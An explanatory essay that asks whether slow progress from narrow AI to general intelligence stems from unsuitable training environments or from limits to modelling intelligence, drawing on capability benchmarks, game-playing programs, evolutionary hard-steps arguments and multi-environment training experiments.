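# Why progress from narrow AI to general intelligence has been slow: unsuitable environments or limits to modelling intelligence

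## What is to be explained, and the two explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people. The field's founders wanted a machine with all of that ability. For most of the seventy years since, researchers have mainly produced programs that can do little beyond one job, such as playing chess or filtering email. They disagree about why. Some blame the settings in which the systems learn, especially digital ones, which tend to reward a single skill. Others blame the designs, either because nobody has yet worked out what intelligence consists of or because no program could ever capture it.

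Narrow AI is a system competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A satellite navigation device, for example, can find a fast route across a city but cannot help with other tasks. General intelligence is the ability to learn and perform well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A teenager starting a first job in a café shows it by learning to use the till, work the coffee machine and deal with difficult customers within a week or two.

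A learner is a model together with the algorithm that trains it. In a spam filter, the model might be a list of numbers for how strongly each word suggests junk, and the training algorithm is the rule that adjusts those numbers when the user marks a message. The environment is everything a learner trains on or acts in, which for the spam filter is the incoming mail and the user's marks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines an environment as a set of dynamics (how things change, and how they respond to actions) plus a reward function that scores the results. By that definition, changing what counts as success changes the environment even if every email stays the same.

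### Has progress been slow?

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in the proposal for a research project at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) says he expected it to take only a few months to build machines that think, learn and reason as people do. Instead, researchers spent decades building systems that each specialised in one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson later won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. From about 2012 neural networks brought large advances in translation, speech recognition and the board game Go, mostly with a separate system for each task. By 2002 most research had already moved so far from the original goal that Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss gave that goal a new name, artificial general intelligence (AGI), for the title of a book.

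Voss and Jovanović blame the slow progress on what they call the narrow AI trap. Under pressure for quick results, programmers use their own ingenuity to beat a benchmark, so the intelligence is in the programmers and not in the program. Voss and Jovanović have a stake in this diagnosis because they also recommend their own design, but their account of the history holds up even if one sets that design aside.

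The last four years look very different. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds about half the time. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these time horizons: 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model was solving some of the hardest tasks METR had.

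On 20 November 2026, METR published an update that added much longer tasks to the set, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

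A second measure, the research institute Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a roughly similar result. It puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

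Naam cites the rule to criticise the view it is part of. From data that OpenAI and Google have released about their staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the index using METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap, but not all of it, arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the area may be up to ten times faster.

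Other tests on real work agree with Naam's numbers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. But the rate varied widely by type of task. It was 79% for monitoring a training run and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

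Forecasts made or current in 2026 are correspondingly far apart. The AI 2027 scenario, which Naam takes as the fast extreme, had AI completing software tasks more than a year long by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AGI may come within a decade or less, but they also allow that the current approach may hit its natural limits by 2030. Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she guessed the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By early March she thought this much too conservative. If the working week in METR's November update means 40 hours, the longest horizon reached her 80th percentile six weeks before the end of the year, though on a changed set of tasks.

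Progress was slow in the decades after Dartmouth, but "slow" is a poor description of the period since 2023. An explanation has to account for why AI took so long to begin gaining breadth, and why that breadth is still so patchy.

### Whether narrow success leads to general success

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a fallacy to treat each narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which she argued that a chess computer's intelligence may differ in kind from what people use in everyday life, in which case advances in one need not carry over to the other. It also cites Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that computers reach adult level at checkers fairly easily but struggle to match a one-year-old at perception and movement.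 That order would be surprising if narrow and general skill lay on a single scale.

Genewein and colleagues do speak of a continuum of intelligence. They take it from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives more weight to the simpler ones. This doesn't really conflict with Mitchell, because one system can have a higher average than another without a series of small improvements leading from one to the other. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could keep improving at Go indefinitely with little change in its average.

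A more radical objection is that general intelligence is a confused target. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. In their view, people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and at similar tasks, and they overlook the rest because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player. Any decent chess program beats him, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

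Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best on every problem. In place of AGI they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. They would judge it by how fast it adapts to a new task.

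The reply about limits is correct, but if limits ruled out generality, nothing could be general, because every physical machine has finite memory and time. The word would then no longer distinguish a person from a route planner. A person can learn far more unfamiliar tasks than a route planner can, and the definition of general intelligence above requires only this difference of degree. The objection's point about environments still holds. If no learner is best in every environment, "general" always means general over some range of tasks, and anyone who uses the word has to specify that range.

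### Four forms of the two explanations

The moderate form of the environmental explanation holds that the environments used so far did not reward general skill, but that better digital ones could. Richard Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, that few environments lead a learner to general intelligence, is a view of this kind. The strong form holds that no digital environment can do this, and that a learner needs a body in the physical world. Mitchell leans somewhat towards the strong form. She lists as another fallacy the idea that intelligence is entirely in the brain, and she doubts that machines can extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world.

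The moderate form of the conceptual explanation is that our models of intelligence lack a component or a theory which somebody could still find. Voss and Jovanović take this view, and their requirements include learning in real time and the ability to monitor one's own reasoning. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasize world models, which are internal representations that predict what will follow from an action. The strong form is that no algorithm or mathematical model can capture intelligence, or that none can feasibly do so.

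These forms make different predictions about what happens when one thing changes and the other does not.

| Explanation | Better digital environments, same learner | Better learner, same digital environments |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental, moderate | Large gains on unfamiliar tasks | Small gains, mostly on the tasks in training |
| Environmental, strong | Gains that level off short of general intelligence | The same ceiling, until the learner gets a body |
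| Conceptual, moderate | Gains that level off until someone supplies the missing part | A clear jump on unfamiliar tasks |
| Conceptual, strong | Gains that level off short of general intelligence | The same ceiling, with or without a body |

The moderate forms are easier to test because each predicts a gain that an experiment can look for. The strong forms predict ceilings, which are harder to test. Rising scores cannot rule out a ceiling, because a curve that will level off next year looks the same now as one that will not, and repeated failures cannot prove that a ceiling exists. General intelligence from digital training alone would refute both strong forms. Telling them apart requires evidence from robots, because the strong environmental form predicts that a suitable learner with a body would succeed and the strong conceptual form does not.

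The moderate forms of both explanations could be true together, and the pattern in recent figures fits either one. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The environmental explanation is that judgment lags because it lacks the reliable reward that makes checkable tasks good for training. The conceptual explanation is that judgment requires something present models lack. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggles to learn from experience in a complex board game. This suggests a missing component, but it could also mean that few training environments have rewarded improvement over repeated attempts.

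### Compute as a third explanation

Perhaps the learners and the environments were both adequate, and the computers were too small. Compute is the amount of calculation spent on training or running a system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that calculation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, and that spending on hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, or about a millionfold in total. This growth is a possible alternative to any other explanation of why systems became broader in this period.

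Voss and Jovanović doubt that hardware is the main bottleneck, and cite the success of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT arrived after most of that decade of growth, and its success would look much the same if a lack of compute had been the main bottleneck. Better evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

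There are reasons to be cautious about METR's finding. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, and that METR itself warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding also concerns only the acceleration, so it leaves open how much of the underlying steady progress comes from steadily growing compute.

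Learning in richer environments usually takes more computation. If a learner that practised in a thousand simulated worlds beats one that practised in a single maze, it may have won because it took many more steps. A fair experiment therefore gives both learners the same amount of raw computation, without adjusting for the efficiency of their algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvement alone cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about threefold a year. That efficiency is part of the learner, so adjusting for it would hide part of what the experiment is meant to measure.

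### Why credit cannot always be divided

Suppose a laboratory trains an old and a new learner, each in a poor and a rich environment, with equal compute in all four cases. It then scores each trained learner from 0 to 100 on tasks that were not in its training. The scores here are invented.

| | Poor environment | Rich environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old learner | 10 | 40 |
| New learner | 12 | 70 |

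Going from the old learner in the poor environment to the new learner in the rich one raises the score by 60 points, from 10 to 70. How much of that gain is attributed to the environment depends on which change comes first. Upgrading the environment first raises the score from 10 to 40, and the new learner then raises it to 70, so each change adds 30 points. Upgrading the learner first raises the score from 10 to 12, and the rich environment then raises it to 70, so the environment adds 58 of the 60 points.

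Credit for the gain is hard to divide because 28 points of it appear only when both changes are made. The rich environment alone adds 30 points and the new learner alone adds 2. Splitting the other 28 equally would credit the environment with 44 points and the learner with 16, but an equal split is only a convention. If the new learner had scored 42 in the rich environment, there would have been no surplus, and the credit would have been 30 and 2 whichever change was made first. Credit can therefore sometimes be divided, but finding out whether it can requires scores for all four combinations of learner and environment.

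Testing only some combinations of learner and environment can lead to large errors. A laboratory with only the poor environment would see the new learner gain 2 points and might well abandon it. If a laboratory had only the old learner, it would see a 30-point gain from the richer environment and conclude that only environments mattered.

The recent history of AI has this problem on a large scale. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes both the training algorithm and the reward, so the learner and the environment change at the same time. Compute was also growing throughout. The trend in the best scores therefore provides results for only the top left and bottom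 right cells.

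## Game-playing programs and human evolution: do ordinary environments produce general intelligence?

AI researchers have long used games as test environments because the rules are exact and the winner is clear. Many expected that a program would need considerable general intelligence to beat the best human players. Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaStar all beat top players without it, which suggests that ordinary environments produce narrow skill. Human evolution seems to suggest the opposite, since nobody designed the environment in which people became intelligent. But people are the product of that one success, which makes it hard for them to judge how likely it was.

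### Deep Blue, AlphaGo and AlphaStar

IBM's engineers programmed Deep Blue with most of what it needed, including the rules of chess, a library of openings, and a formula that scored a position on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It won its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov by examining about 200 million positions a second and choosing the move that led to the best score. It was useless for anything else, because the formula applied only to chess positions.

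DeepMind's AlphaGo learned much more of its skill, first by predicting the next move in about 30 million positions from games between people, then by playing against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Its networks took a Go board as input and produced moves and winning chances, so nobody could give them a different kind of problem. Its successor, AlphaZero, needed no human games, and its training algorithm was general enough to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go.

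AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind trained it on records of human games, then had it play in a league of agents, some of which existed only to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 it placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. StarCraft has three playable races with different units, and DeepMind trained a separate agent for each, so the agents were specialists even within one game.

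Comparing these programs with a human Go champion, who can also cook and hold a conversation, is unfair because the champion learned those other skills outside Go. Nobody has ever grown up with only Go to learn from. The programs' narrowness is therefore what the environmental explanation predicts, but they may also have lacked some component that people have.

### What an environment rewards, and what training can reach

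Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, built a general argument on this history in 2020. He supposes that a model is large and flexible enough to be generally intelligent with the right internal settings. He then asks how far a general system would outperform narrow ones in the model's training environment, and whether gradual training there would lead to a general system.

The loss landscape is a way to picture both questions. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the loss measures how badly the network does at its training task. Each location on the landscape is one complete setting of those numbers, and the height of the ground there is the loss. Training starts at a random location and takes small steps downhill. It gets stuck at any local minimum, the bottom of a hollow from which every small step leads up, even if there is a much deeper valley elsewhere.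 Ngo's two questions are then how much lower the ground is where the general systems are, and whether the downhill steps lead there.

Suppose a simulated delivery robot is trained to visit the same ten addresses in a town that never changes. A network that memorises the ten routes makes no mistakes, so a network that can read maps has no advantage over it. If the streets change every day, a network that can read maps does far better, but training may still fail to produce one. A network that can only partly read a map may get lost more often than one that sticks to the main road, in which case training will settle on the main-road strategy.

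The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general systems do far better than narrow ones and training can produce them. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones that combine many tasks. The hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best strategy almost everywhere, because training might not find it.

Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of games. Chess, Go and StarCraft each turned out to require less general intelligence than people had thought. He believes this is because training makes neural networks good at exactly what the feedback rewards. Large networks can memorise even random feedback. Researchers always measure the loss on some particular task, so they have no principled way to reward a network for performing well on tasks it wasn't trained on. They can train it on many tasks,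 but never on anything close to the full range. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data, often helps with new examples of a familiar task. Ngo doubts that anyone knows how far it helps with unfamiliar kinds of task, as mathematics was for humans, who didn't evolve to do it.

Ngo assumes that training will continue to work by small steps that reduce a network's error. A perfect training method would go straight to the network with the lowest error, so the shape of the loss landscape, which maps the error of each possible network, would not matter. He also assumes that designers will build in few assumptions about what a network should learn. He takes this from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computation have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge.

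A supporter of the conceptual explanation will disagree with the second assumption. One critic pointed out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn more from the same text than older designs did. Perhaps some future design will become general in an environment where today's designs do not. Ngo accepted that future learners would be more powerful, but he expected the improvement to apply in every environment, so that the environment would still largely determine whether they became general.

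AlphaZero learned better than AlphaGo in the same environment, and the result was greater skill at Go. The moderate environmental explanation predicts this kind of small, local gain when only the learner improves. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because DeepMind did not design AlphaZero to supply any of the components that Voss and Jovanović, for example, consider missing.

### Had researchers run out of environments?

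Another critic replied to Ngo that environments were plainly not holding the field back. If they were, the critic argued, researchers would have beaten all the existing ones and would be waiting for more. A lack of good simulators had not held back work on Go. Researchers struggled to train one agent to play all of a standard set of 57 Atari games, and struggled with particular games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of correct moves to earn any points. Another 500 Atari games would not have helped. Agents also did poorly on Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels automatically, so a shortage of levels was not the reason.

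Ngo answered that an unsolved environment isn't necessarily useful. *Montezuma's Revenge* is difficult, but a program that mastered it wouldn't necessarily be any closer to general intelligence. The important question is how much faster progress would be in more suitable environments. This reply is fair, but it also weakens his position, because it makes the state of existing benchmarks poor evidence for either side. He conceded that his claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades to come.

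He also proposed a test. Suppose researchers had algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much compute. Would they know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence? If not, environments will become the bottleneck unless somebody works on them first.

Part of this has now happened. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 use about 4,000 times as much compute as those of 2020. Researchers also found something to train on, first text and later problems with checkable answers. Ngo had already agreed in 2020 that the breadth of GPT-3, a language model, was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. But a large collection of automatically checked problems is a purpose-built environment, and building such environments is the kind of work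 he was recommending. His question remains open for tasks that call for judgment, where results have been poor.

### The objection from evolution

If suitable environments are rare, it may seem odd that people became intelligent in one that nobody designed. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have argued from evolution that engineers should be able to build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out this argument, including a premise that its supporters tend to leave unstated. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so this was not very hard for evolution, and therefore it should not be extremely hard for engineers. The doubtful step is inferring that the task was not very hard because evolution succeeded at it.

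Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth series of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. In both cases, anyone able to ask which possibility is true lives on a planet where human-level intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for observers to exist limit what they can observe. Similarly, if a researcher interviews only lottery winners, everyone interviewed will have won, whatever the odds were.

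Ngo uses the same point to defend hard paths. He lists features of early human life that may have mattered, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, a long childhood, teaching, the benefit of detecting people who break norms, dexterous fingers and a flexible voice. Perhaps human intelligence needed only one or two of these. If it needed most of them at once, a designer of training environments would have to recreate the combination without knowing which parts were essential.

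Because only one species has reached general intelligence, Ngo imagines giving animals of other species as many neurons as people have. The new brains weigh no more than the old ones and use no energy. They can evolve for about a hundred million years without human interference, while the animals' bodies stay the same. Ngo expects that almost every species would acquire more narrow skills, but that most would never discover scientific laws or do advanced mathematics. Some are too solitary for communication to be very useful. Others cannot handle complex tools, or would soon be so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence would bring little benefit. If easy-path environments were common, many of these species should reach general intelligence.

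Nobody can run this experiment, so it mainly shows what Ngo expects. He also points out that selection effects would complicate even a favourable result. Chimpanzees share most of their evolutionary history with people, so their success would not be an independent case. More distantly related animals may also share some essential ingredient. For example, DNA can store only limited information, which might prevent brains from relying on a huge number of special-purpose tricks. If many species succeeded because of that limit, an AI system without it might still fail in the same environment.

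The experiment also does not refute several reasons why natural environments reward intelligence poorly. Shulman and Bostrom note that cleverer animals may take longer to mature, and that learning ability is less useful where animals tend to die young. Natural selection also acted heavily on other traits, as in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could reward intelligence directly and gradually make the tests harder. So even if intelligence rarely evolves in nature, it might develop more often in an environment built to produce it.

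*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) claims that general intelligence is not only rare but also among the least successful strategies in the history of life. Cyanobacteria have lasted for around three billion years and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000. But survival time so far is a bad measure of what an environment rewards, because any recent species will score badly on it whatever its abilities. The long success of cyanobacteria shows only that organisms can thrive in most of Earth's environments without any intelligence.

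The evolutionary argument has one limit unrelated to selection effects. People evolved with bodies in the physical world. Their existence shows that some environment can produce general intelligence, but is no evidence that a digital one can.

### What can anyone infer from existing?

How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

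Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from all the observers in some suitable class, here everyone God created. Everybody is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that her existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which cancels the advantage of heads, so she should consider the two equally likely.

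With SSA, the fact that people evolved favours neither Hard nor Non-hard Intelligence, because under both of them all intelligent observers come from successful planets. With SIA, it overwhelmingly favours Non-hard Intelligence, which produces about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us and so becomes about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely. No fossil evidence could outweigh that. Some people will see this as a reason to reject SIA. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

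There is a third position, which the physicist Daniel Whitmire developed for the origin of life. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises it. The physicist Brandon Carter had argued that, since people exist, the probability that life arose on Earth is 1 whether life arises easily or not, so the observation cannot favour either hypothesis. Whitmire objects that one should ask how probable life on Earth would have been before anyone knew it was there. It would have been more probable if life arises easily, so its presence supports that view. The same reasoning would make human intelligence evidence for easy paths. I think it's fair to say that

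 this leaves the main difficulty in place, because with enough planets somebody somewhere would make the same observation under either hypothesis.

SSA does allow inferences from anything in Earth's history that observers did not need in order to exist. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, echolocation is initially assumed to be equally likely to evolve on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth then makes the 100% figure a hundred times as likely as the 1% figure. The timing of the main events in evolution and the abilities of other animals provide this kind of evidence about intelligence.

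### Hard steps or slow planets

In 1983 Carter noticed that people appeared when the Sun was about halfway through its expected life of 10 billion years. There is no obvious reason why the time that intelligence takes to evolve should resemble the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should have appeared on a younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, it hardly ever evolves, and on the few planets where it does, it probably appears late in the time that the planet is habitable. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. He attributed this to a small number of hard steps, which are necessary events that each take longer, on average, than the time a planet has available.

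Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's analogy for such steps. A person has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Three of them would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so almost everyone fails. In a typical success, those three locks might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times are similar because anyone who spent longer on a lock ran out of time. So the time a hard step took is almost no guide to how hard it was, but the time left over at the end is a clue to how many hard steps there were.

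According to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025), if a planet is habitable for a time *t* and there are *n* hard steps, the last one happens on average at *nt*/(*n* + 1). By Carter's figures, people appeared near the halfway point, which implies a single hard step. More recent estimates give Earth only about another billion years of habitability, so people appeared about 80% of the way through, which implies four. The spread around these averages is wide. Still, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution cannot have depended on hundreds of lucky breaks, and that at most one hard step is likely in the six million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

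Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been no hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that these events are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts. But each seems improbable largely because it seems to have happened only once, and there are other explanations for that.

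One explanation is that the other instances died out. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed more than a billion years ago. Biologists long believed that this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know about them. Another explanation is that the first organisms to make a breakthrough occupied the available niche and kept later arrivals out.

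Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because Earth became suitable for them late. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of the present level of oxygen to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so Earth has been suitable for humans for about the last 9% of its history. Carter had treated it as suitable throughout. On their account, something like humans may be fairly likely to evolve on any planet that develops in the same way.

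Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They also say that suitable conditions explain why a breakthrough came no earlier, but not how it came about. Watson considers their view defensible but prefers a compromise, in which a few hard steps each set off slow changes to the planet. He allows about 1.5 billion years in total for these delays, during which no further step could occur. Adding the delay *D* changes the formula to (*nt* + *D*)/(*n* + 1). With *t* at 5.7 billion years and people appearing 80% of the way through that period, *n* is about 2.7, which suggests two or three hard steps, including the emergence of people.

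Telescope observations may eventually make it possible to decide between the two views. Finding that oxygen-rich atmospheres with traces of methane are common on Earth-like planets would be evidence against Watson's version, while finding that they are very rare would be evidence against the view of Mills and colleagues.

Most of this matters less for AI, because programmers do not have to reproduce steps such as photosynthesis. The step that matters most is the last one, from clever animals to people. Oxygen does little to explain it, because animals had enough oxygen for some 400 million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any point in the last 500 million years, so he counts the emergence of people as a hard step.

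Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, suggest that the two great obstacles in the history of life were the genetic code and symbolic language. Both involve a code and something that interprets it, and neither is much use without the other. A word, for example, is pointless if no listener understands it. The code must also help to build or maintain its own interpreter. Getting all of this to emerge together is difficult, and a small disturbance can undo it. They support this with a game-theoretic model, but present the link to the rarity of intelligent life as a conjecture.

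If they are right about language, human intelligence could be very hard to evolve and much easier to engineer, because a system trained on human text does not have to invent a language that no one else yet understands. One of Ngo's critics made this point in 2020, and Ngo accepted it, but he thought other ingredients would be harder to supply. Flexible hands are valuable only in a world with many things to handle, and he considered even the best video games far too crude to provide one. He also suggested that an AI system might need thousands or millions of examples of scientific theories to learn to invent new ones, and history has not produced that many.

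### What other animals add

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and deceive rivals about where they have hidden food. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants also use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

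People could have existed without any of these clever relatives, so the selection effect does not guarantee that we would find them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat them, even under SSA, as evidence against the idea that the path from the first nervous systems to complex learning and tool use was extremely hard. For Ngo's argument, this means that quite different natural environments rewarded fairly flexible intelligence, and that evolution could reach it by small steps in several of them.

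One weakness of this evidence is that these animals all inherited features from a common ancestor, an early worm. Eyes have evolved many times, for example, but they all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the animals inherited from that ancestor. Every later brain may likewise depend on nerve cells, or on some obscure feature of the worm, that arose by extraordinary luck. If so, an engineer would have to supply an equivalent, perhaps without knowing what the original feature was.

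A crow's intelligence may also be a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom compare this possibility with chess programs, which outplay people but use methods that do not extend to other tasks. A crow is much more versatile than Deep Blue, but its brain may still work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human-level intelligence. If so, we can learn little from crows about how hard it would be to reach that level.

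Nobody has found a second species with human-level intelligence. Ngo warns against reading much into this, because if elephants had got there first, they would now be wondering why primates had not. Mills and colleagues add that people may have stopped other species from following by taking over the niche and driving rivals to extinction, possibly including the Neanderthals. They also cite comparative research that found no higher human ability without some precursor in other animals. On that view, the difference between people and other animals is one of degree.

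Competition from humans would explain why no other species has evolved human-level intelligence since we did, but not why none did in the hundreds of millions of years before humans, when animals already had enough oxygen. Perhaps the final steps required rare luck, or perhaps brains took a long time to accumulate many ordinary improvements. The evidence from animals suggests that intelligence like that of crows and elephants evolves fairly easily, but it leaves uncertain how easily human-level intelligence evolves.

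### Could engineers repeat evolution?

Even if intelligence was not very hard to evolve, repeating the process on computers might take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom roughly estimated how much. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects with 10<sup>5</sup> neurons each have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total, which they multiply by ten to include other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies the total by a billion, giving 10<sup>37</sup> operations per second. With simpler or more detailed models, their estimates range from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they calculated that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not be enough.

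This estimate covers only the brains. Simulating a realistic world for them to live in would take far more computation, whereas evolution had the physical world already. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to learn in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think repeating important parts of evolution that way might take millions of years. If general intelligence needed an environment as detailed as nature, as the strong environmental explanation might suggest, engineers would have no hope of imitating evolution.

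Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would work better than a copy of nature at producing general intelligence. Such an environment would also avoid much of evolution's waste. They cannot say how much computation this would save, but suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

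## Training one agent in many worlds

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether a designed environment can reward general skill better than ordinary ones do. They keep the learner roughly the same, train it in more worlds or more varied ones, and then test it in worlds it has never seen. The moderate environmental explanation predicts that agents with more varied training will do better in the unseen worlds. They do when those worlds resemble the training worlds, but the evidence is weaker when the worlds differ more, and some agents get worse.

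### From new levels to new rules

In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels. They trained the same type of agent on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game, then tested it on levels from the full range. With few training levels, agents in almost every game did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones. In some games the gap closed only with about 10,000 training levels. Every agent practised for the same number of steps, so the improvement came from the variety of levels, not extra compute.

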